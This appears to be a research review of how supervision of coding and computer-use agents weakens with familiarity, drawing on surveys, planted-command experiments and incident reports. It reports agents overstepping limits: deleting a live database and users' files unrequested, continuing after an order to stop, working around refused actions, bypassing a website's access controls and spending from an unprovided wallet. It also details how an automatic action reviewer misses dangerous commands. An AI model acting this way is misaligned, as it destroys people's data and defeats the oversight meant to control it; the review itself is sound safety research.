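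OpenAI's own staff also give agents broad permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had given the agent standing permission to launch another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. They presumably know more about agents than most users do, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason they grant these permissions.

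However, such figures can grow without anyone becoming more careless. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. If each user had a constant 2% chance of doing either in a given week, 64% would have done so after 50 weeks. The share with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of that growth may also be accumulation, since rules stay in place until someone deletes them.

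Whatever the reason for a broad rule, its effect is the same. The user sees no prompt for the commands it covers, so the catch rate of prompts for those commands is zero. (Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside, but they apply again when the user leaves it.)

### Other coding agents and computer use

Other companies have also reduced the number of decisions they put to users. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in Auto-review mode than with manual approval, and by April 2026 that mode accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI. Cursor has made its version the default for new users, and it interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats in that mode. If a developer gives fewer approvals after such a change, we can't attribute the drop to familiarity.

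Rapid growth in users makes trends in average behaviour even harder to interpret. According to Johnston and colleagues, the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so at least four-fifths of those active at the end of the period were not active at the start. The average could stay steady even if long-standing users changed their behaviour a lot, because newcomers would outnumber them.

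*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data from outside the companies. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. But users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and this rate stayed stable over time and hardly depended on how much code the agent wrote. Users also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of its turns.

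This counts against the idea that developers hand over the work and stop paying attention. But developers who publish their sessions may take more care than others, and the stable rate is for all users by calendar date, so it doesn't show what happens as one person gains experience. Users also don't complain about every flaw in finished work. They complained at about the same rate whether agents wrote the code almost alone or people wrote it themselves, although the agents' code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, by an automated scanner's count, compared with 0.12 for the code people wrote.

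Even with Codex's Auto-review on, the user must still approve the agent's use of a desktop application, according to *Auto-review* in OpenAI's Codex documentation. A person could therefore see few prompts while the agent writes code and more when it starts using other programs.

The closest usage data come from the February study, in which Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents its customers had built. About half of these actions were outside software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures don't separate new users from experienced ones. Anthropic suggests that the move from approving to watching may be slower outside software, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it. Developers can also test new code before releasing it, while an email takes effect as soon as an agent sends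 it.

### The same reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared 400 reviewers of agents' pull requests in open-source projects with their own earlier behaviour. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. The reviewers made 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Comparing people with themselves removes the problem that those who keep reviewing may differ from those who stop.

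| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

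Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers who trusted the agents for good reason would approve more but keep inspecting the code just as closely. But the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most.

This argument has a weakness, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line would approve more of it and write fewer comments. Similarly, the rate of requests for changes is roughly the share of pull requests that need changes multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. That rate halved, which could mean that the agents made half as many mistakes or that the reviewers missed far more of them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

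They do rule out some other explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more of the agents' work just because each request gave them less to review. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient towards everyone, since approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose. But the agents received updates during those months, so reviewers may have come to favour their work because it had improved.

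The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date. They found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date. The two effects are hard to separate because a reviewer's fiftieth review always comes later than the tenth.

The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers may have had a growing backlog. If so, they had less time for each pull request, and someone new to agents but equally overloaded might show the same loss of care.

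Pull requests are also easier to review carefully than permission prompts, because the reviewer can take hours and nothing takes effect until someone merges the change. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) also followed people, surveying 95 engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. The engineers reported shifting from writing code towards checking it. The survey covered how they saw their work, and neither study tracked individual developers' decisions about which actions to let an agent take. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise agents, leaves the long-term effects of different supervision styles to future research.

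### What developers say about familiarity and trust

Logs don't record why someone approved a permission request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their reasons and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less after it had worked reliably several times.

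The interviews suggest that developers relax their supervision for several reasons. One participant worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". This is close to habituation. Another grew more trusting as the tools improved, which may be reasonable. Others relaxed because the agent was working in a sandbox. One participant described skipping review altogether with only three hours left to deliver something, and also said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims".

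Familiarity didn't affect everyone in the same direction, either. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Most practitioners (76.6%) say they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56.1% say they would never give an agent administrator access. If they do this reliably, they could approve most other prompts at a glance and still stop the worst actions, provided they can recognise those actions from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the counterexample of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine whatever code the script contains.

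People probably overstate their care. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a much smaller group, in which 3 of 16 people read the requests carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Self-reports also can't show what share of dangerous commands people catch, since people don't know which ones they have missed. Anthropic measured that share directly in a test with 1,053 paid testers.

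### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write may be no more careful than others about approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference well within the margin of error.

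The 61% covers anyone who was lax about at least one of seven types of action, so it doesn't mean that most careful reviewers are lax about all of them. Among all developers, the share who were lax about a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be sensible.

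People who inspected the exact code changes were an exception. They less often approved four types of action without checking, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check. The difference may also arise because people who like to look at details do so everywhere.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

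Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. People who let more through may instead have more incidents of their own to report, much as the Shanghai workers with past hand injuries were more likely to be hurt again. Wu and colleagues asked everyone only once, so they can't tell whether the lax approvals came before or after the incidents. The 43% also comes from just 46 people. Even so, the result doesn't support the hope that hearing about incidents is enough to keep developers alert.

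A survey taken at a single time also has trouble separating the effect of familiarity from differences between people. If people with two years' experience approve more freely than people with two months', the early adopters may have been bolder from the start. Individual differences seem to matter a great deal. In Wu and colleagues' data, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%.

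Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who gave an agent more autonomy compensated by limiting what it could reach or by checking the remaining requests more closely. These people tended to approve more actions without close review, and none of the 110 comparisons between autonomy in an activity and the use of a particular safeguard showed a significant link. Developers say they want something between constant prompts and none. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often an agent asks for guidance, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

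## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's dangerous actions

Usage logs can't show how many dangerous actions developers let through. Experiments that plant dangerous actions among ordinary ones can.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest experiment of this kind before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode's AI reviewer on the same commands.

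The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic reports both totals and how many commands each caught that the other missed. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

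Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers for each command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The two therefore tended to miss the same commands, probably because some looked less dangerous than others.

### The decline within a session

Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After they had seen 50 or more prompts, they rejected about 5%, while auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat. Better agents might explain why people approved more in the usage data, but they can't explain this decline, because the planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared.

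But the decline accounts for only a small part of the failure, because the testers missed most of the commands even when they had seen few prompts. If they had kept up their early catch rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143.

The size of the decline is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers at each stage. If 100 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts and five rejected it, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate would run from about 2% to 11%. Also, if the command appeared after a fixed time rather than a fixed number of prompts, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would be the ones who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the start.

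A decline within one session is also different from familiarity built up over months. In the earlier experiment on security warnings, people's attention partly recovered between working days. If the same happens with permission prompts, a developer might start each morning at 17%, however long they have used the agent. Or the starting rate might fall over the months. Some of the testers may also have arrived with habits from earlier work. A vendor could test this by planting harmless fake commands in real sessions, with users' consent, and comparing users in their first week with those in their second year.

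### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The gap between people and auto mode depends on which commands the testers saw, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

The testers also had little to lose, because a deletion in a workspace built for a study harms nobody. Approving it may have been a reasonable way to continue with the task. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt.

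Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's earlier tests of auto mode do include false alarms. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Riskier actions go to the reviewing model, which receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks the actions that the first pass flagged.

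This system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far (95% interval roughly 8% to 30%). Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) may not mean that the agent can overwrite the branch's history. A user who reads the prompt has an advantage here, because they know what they meant. The 1,053 testers could hardly use it, because the planted commands were unrelated to what they intended.

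Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. It also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is good only if they review them much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

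These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 per 100,000 manual sessions and 72 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if blocked actions make a flag more likely. The flagged auto mode sessions would then include many in which the check had prevented the harm.

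Users also chose their own mode. Users who followed Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for the most dangerous work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions may contain more actions, and if they do, the comparison understates auto mode's advantage per action.

If we ignore these problems, the comparison suggests that real users catch a much larger share of dangerous actions than the testers did. Serious harm was 2.6 times as common in manual sessions as in auto mode sessions, so if auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions, people would miss about 45% and catch about 55%. This estimate is very rough, partly because it treats rates per session as rates per action. But it is a reason not to assume that developers at work catch only 13.6%.

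The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He therefore looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage even when nobody catches a dangerous action.

Refusing an agent's action doesn't always prevent the harm. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals the agent continued another way, and that it was unclear whether it was still within the intended limit. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent also looks for another way to finish the task. Experiments that count each refusal as a success may therefore overstate how much harm people and automatic checks prevent.

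### When unsafe requests are common

Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers had no other task.

Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent later asks to send that auditor a file. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information about such requests.

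| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

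More information helped people recognise unsafe requests. Arranging the facts around the overall effect may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero.

Even with the short description, people rejected unsafe requests more than three times as often as Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed in many ways, but the gap is probably partly because unsafe requests were rarer for Anthropic's testers. People searching images also miss more targets when the targets are rare.

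The volunteers' level of suspicion wouldn't be practical in ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, people who behaved like the group in the last row would reject nearly 190 safe requests for every unsafe one they caught. They would soon have to become less suspicious or stop using the agent.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether making prompts rarer and more relevant would help. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

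One group approved or rejected every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. For another group, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions, even though it saw fewer prompts and most of them deserved a refusal.

Fatigue and rarity can't fully explain that result. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. More than 80% in each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but does little harm. Excluding that action, the two groups' blocking rates were 68% and 60%.

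A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the overreach they were then asked about. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without those participants.

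When a check finds a dangerous action and then asks the user about it, the share of dangerous actions stopped is the check's catch rate multiplied by the user's. In Yan's second group, the model found all of the overreach, but people stopped only 54% of it. A check that blocks actions by itself, as Claude Code's auto mode usually does, doesn't rely on the user to stop them, but it also blocks some actions the user would have wanted.

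Yan's participants had no real money or private data at stake, and the study took them about 11 minutes. The results provide little evidence about people who have used an assistant for a year.

### Looking without finding

People can also miss problems even when they check carefully. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden defect. The defects were in finished work rather than dangerous commands, so participants had time to look for them.

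Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so lack of effort wasn't the main problem. But they followed a relevant line of checking far enough to produce evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't understand the evidence. Someone who asks the agent to "check the code" is trying to find problems but may not know which ones to look for.

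People who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. With only 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it provides no evidence that using agents teaches people to spot the agents' failures the way using a saw teaches them to notice a binding blade.

Feedback seems to have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks may also have contributed.

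The extra caution after a failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

### Supervising agents that use a browser

Most of the experiments with computer-use agents also concern wrong results rather than harmful actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

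The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve other people used it to judge whether the agent's answers were right. They were correct 77% of the time, only slightly more than the 73% they scored with a copy of the standard display. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would have scored 50%. People found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

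*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people stop harmful actions. In the study, people supervised an agent on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising than when browsing alone. But they reported noticing slightly fewer of the tricks. They did better mainly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. This caution works even if the supervisor doesn't understand the danger, but it also stops harmless tasks. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

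An agent could instead pause and ask the user to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when these pauses save time. Their model compares the time spent on a check with the time needed to find an error later and redo the steps that followed it.

Suppose an agent needs eight steps of 20 seconds each, and each step has a 12.5% chance of going wrong. The chance of an error in the first four steps is

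1 − 0.875⁴ ≈ 41%

A check after the fourth step would then save the agent 80 seconds of redoing the last four steps. The average saving is about 33 seconds, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than that. If each step fails only once in 1,000 times, the average saving is about a third of a second, and the check wastes time.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people and simulated agents. Tasks took 13.5% less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The extra checks saved time mostly when the error came early, and they made the task slightly slower when it came late.

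In the model, people are assumed to find any error when they check, and the agent is assumed to be able to redo the work. Both assumptions may fail for a command that deletes a live database. The time lost redoing steps is also a poor measure of such damage. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions in future work, however reliable the agent is.

### How much the lost vigilance matters

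Anthropic's figures can go into the earlier formula for expected harm, H = N × q × (1 − c) × s. If the catch rate, c, falls from 17% to 5% and nothing else changes, harm per action is multiplied by

(1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 1.14

The testers' vigilance fell by more than two-thirds, but harm per action would rise by only 14% because they had caught few dangerous actions to begin with.

Now suppose the agent also becomes ten times less likely to attempt something dangerous. Harm per action is then multiplied by 0.114, so total harm rises only if the number of actions grows by more than a factor of 8.7. That would be a large increase for one developer, but less so for all developers together, because the number of people using agents is also growing fast.

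The result differs greatly for people who start out more careful. The table assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of their catch rate as the testers did. The middle row starts from the rough estimate of 55% for real users, and the last row describes a hypothetical, very careful reviewer.

| Catch rate before and after | Harm per action, same agent | Harm per action, agent errs ten times less often | Growth in actions that cancels the improvement |
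|---|---|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 1.14 times | 0.11 times | 8.7-fold |
| 55% to 16% | 1.9 times | 0.19 times | 5.4-fold |
| 90% to 26% | 7.4 times | 0.74 times | 1.4-fold |

A very careful reviewer who grew lax would lose most of the benefit of a much better agent. If the number of actions then rose by even 50%, total harm would be higher than before.

For people like the testers, whether a person or an automatic check reviews the commands matters far more than the decline in the person's attention. Replacing a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands with an automatic check that catches 89% would cut harm per action almost eightfold. But if a reviewer really catches 90%, replacing them with a check that catches 83% would raise harm per action by 70%. Both figures assume that the actions people miss are as harmful, on average, as those the automatic check misses.

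## Reported accidents with coding and computer-use agents

Accident reports describe what went wrong in people's own work, while experiments measure how often people catch dangerous actions that researchers have planted. The reports sometimes show whether inattention contributed to the accident.

### 290 reports of misused file access

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The paper excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

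Of the 290 reports, only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate how an attacker could cause harm, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

Most reports have more than one cause. The model made a mistake in 168, and the safeguards in the program around it fell short in 218. User review played a part in 105, or 36%. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

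Neither group covers a user who sees an obviously dangerous command and approves it anyway, the failure Anthropic measured in its experiment with 1,053 testers. People may rarely do this with their own files, but they are also unlikely to report it, because a GitHub issue is usually a complaint about the product. Injured machine operators, by contrast, most often blamed their own carelessness when interviewers asked what had led to the injury.

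Of the reports, 80 (28%) involved auto-approval. About a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in the bypass mode, so the setting may be hardly more common in the reports than in ordinary use, and the reports don't show that it is dangerous, either. This comparison is rough because the reports cover many agents and most of them predate the Claude Code figure.

### How a harmless-looking command can destroy files

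A permission prompt shows the text of a command, but that text may be little more than the name of a program, and the effect depends on what the program contains. For example, "cargo build" compiles software written in the language Rust. If an attacker has tampered with an outside package that the project relies on, the prompt looks the same, but the command can also read the user's private login key and change the computer's settings.

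One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder instead, because a bare tilde stands for that folder on the command line. To catch the mistake, the user would have had to know this rule and notice that the agent hadn't marked the tilde as part of a file name.

Other commands are too long to read comfortably. When asked to replace one word in a file, Codex wrapped the edit in a script with its own error checks. It also offered to stop asking about commands beginning with "sed -i", which would let it edit any file such a command can reach.

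The researchers tested the problem with 11 tiny projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks code style, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten of them. When the researchers gave it a list of the files each command had changed and a way to undo the changes, it reversed the damage in eight of the 11. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but the system held them back until the user could review them.

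The same model did much better when it could see a command's effects. People would probably improve too, though this test included no human reviewers.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

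The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found mismatched login details and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It needed an API token, a password that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent's single request deleted the live database within nine seconds, apparently along with its recent backups.

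Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by other programs took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too. Crane complained that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to choose.

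Crane runs a software company with customers of five years' standing, so this was no newcomer to software, but the post doesn't say how long Crane had used coding agents or whether Cursor was asking for approval. A prompt would have shown a request containing the word "volumeDelete" and a long identification code. An attentive user might well have refused, since nobody had asked for a deletion. But the code didn't reveal that the volume held live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. (A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.)

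Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions without a request, but nothing forced the model to follow them. Whether or not anyone was watching, a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay before deletion would have made it easy to reverse.

### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on its user's computer and manages email and calendars. It does the same kind of work as computer-use agents, but can do so without clicking through a screen. In February 2026 it deleted much of the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

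Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. According to Fortune (2026), the real inbox was so large that the agent lost this instruction. When a task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the program around it condenses the earlier parts, and instructions can disappear. Instructions were lost this way in 28 of the 290 reports.

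Yue saw what was happening and sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to halt it, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*.

Yue said afterwards that she "got overconfident" because the agent had worked so well on the test inbox. This is the clearest case here of good experience leading someone to take a risk, and it happened to an expert. She was still paying attention during the accident and noticed the deletions while they were under way. Her mistake came earlier, when she gave the agent more access because of a trial that couldn't have revealed the problem. The test inbox was too small to push the instruction out of the model's memory, however long the trial lasted.

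Watching the agent more carefully would have helped only if Yue had been at the computer. An email account that required her approval for bulk deletions would have stopped the agent even after it lost the instruction.

### Files deleted by GPT-5.6

In July 2026 several developers reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. Joey Kudish said the model finished its task correctly, then began a cleanup that nobody had requested and deleted files from his home folder, but he had backups. Bruno Lemos said it ran destructive tests that emptied the tables of a live database. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac and acknowledged that he had been using full-access mode.

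Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files. In the statement quoted by Willison (2026), he says most of these accidents happened with full access on and both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer off. The model tried to change HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

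The usual sandbox should have prevented this, but users in full-access mode had turned it off before the task began, and they saw no prompt they could have refused.

The reports don't show whether long experience had made these users bolder, but experience with an earlier model could have misled them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, states that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Months of safely giving GPT-5.5 full access would therefore have made GPT-5.6 look safer than it was.

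OpenAI also advised users to supervise the agent, particularly during long tasks. In one of OpenAI's own cases, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders, possibly destroying unsaved work. Because the number of machines was what the user expected, they would have had to check which machines the agent was working on to catch the mistake.

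### What attention could have prevented

| What went wrong | Example | Could an attentive user have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved a visibly dangerous command | Anthropic's testers | Yes |
| The user had turned off prompts and the sandbox | Shumer's files | Only by choosing safer settings beforehand |
| The prompt hid the effect | A build command with a malicious package | Only by inspecting the package first |
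| The agent ignored an order to stop | Yue's inbox | Only by cutting it off at the computer |
| No ordinary user was watching | OpenAI's internal tests | No |

Growing familiarity could plausibly cause the first two failures, by making people read less or loosen their settings. It has much less to do with the others. Crane mentions another case of an agent ignoring an order. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran more commands anyway. A member of the Cursor team acknowledged a critical bug.

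OpenAI's published cases of agent misbehaviour mostly belong in the last row. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that there were 19 of them by 16 October 2026. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model under test paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. These cases are worrying for other reasons, but they provide little evidence about whether developers become careless.

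### Who is harmed, and whether anyone can undo it

A saw injures its user or someone standing nearby. Yue, Kudish and Shumer likewise lost their own data, but much of the harm from the PocketOS deletion fell on rental firms that had never dealt with the agent. A single mistaken command can affect thousands of people, so agent accidents probably vary more in severity than saw injuries, and a count of them is a worse measure of the total harm.

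Users do not always notice the harm an agent does, whereas a machine operator notices a cut immediately. Among the reports of damaged or leaked files in which the timing was known, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% remained unaware. Most of the unaware users had their passwords or keys stolen, and security researchers reported the problem. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably larger, because a loss goes unreported if nobody discovers it. Even OpenAI took until September to find the cryptocurrency payment its model had made on 26 June.

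People can often reverse the damage agents cause, which is a large advantage over saws. Where the outcome was known, 31% of the harm was easy to undo, another 29% took substantial effort, and the remaining 40% was at least partly permanent. Most machine injuries heal too, but no safeguard can reverse a cut after it happens. With agents, backups and a delay of, say, 48 hours before deletion can greatly reduce the need for vigilance. These safeguards don't help when secrets are stolen, although the owner of a stolen password can replace it.

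### What the reports leave out

Like the records of hospital patients with saw injuries, these reports don't count the uses that went well, so they can't give an accident rate. They also rarely record how experienced the user was. For the 290 reports, the researchers labelled what the agent did to the files, how far the harm reached, how the agent reacted, when the user noticed and whether the data could be recovered, but not how long the user had worked with agents.

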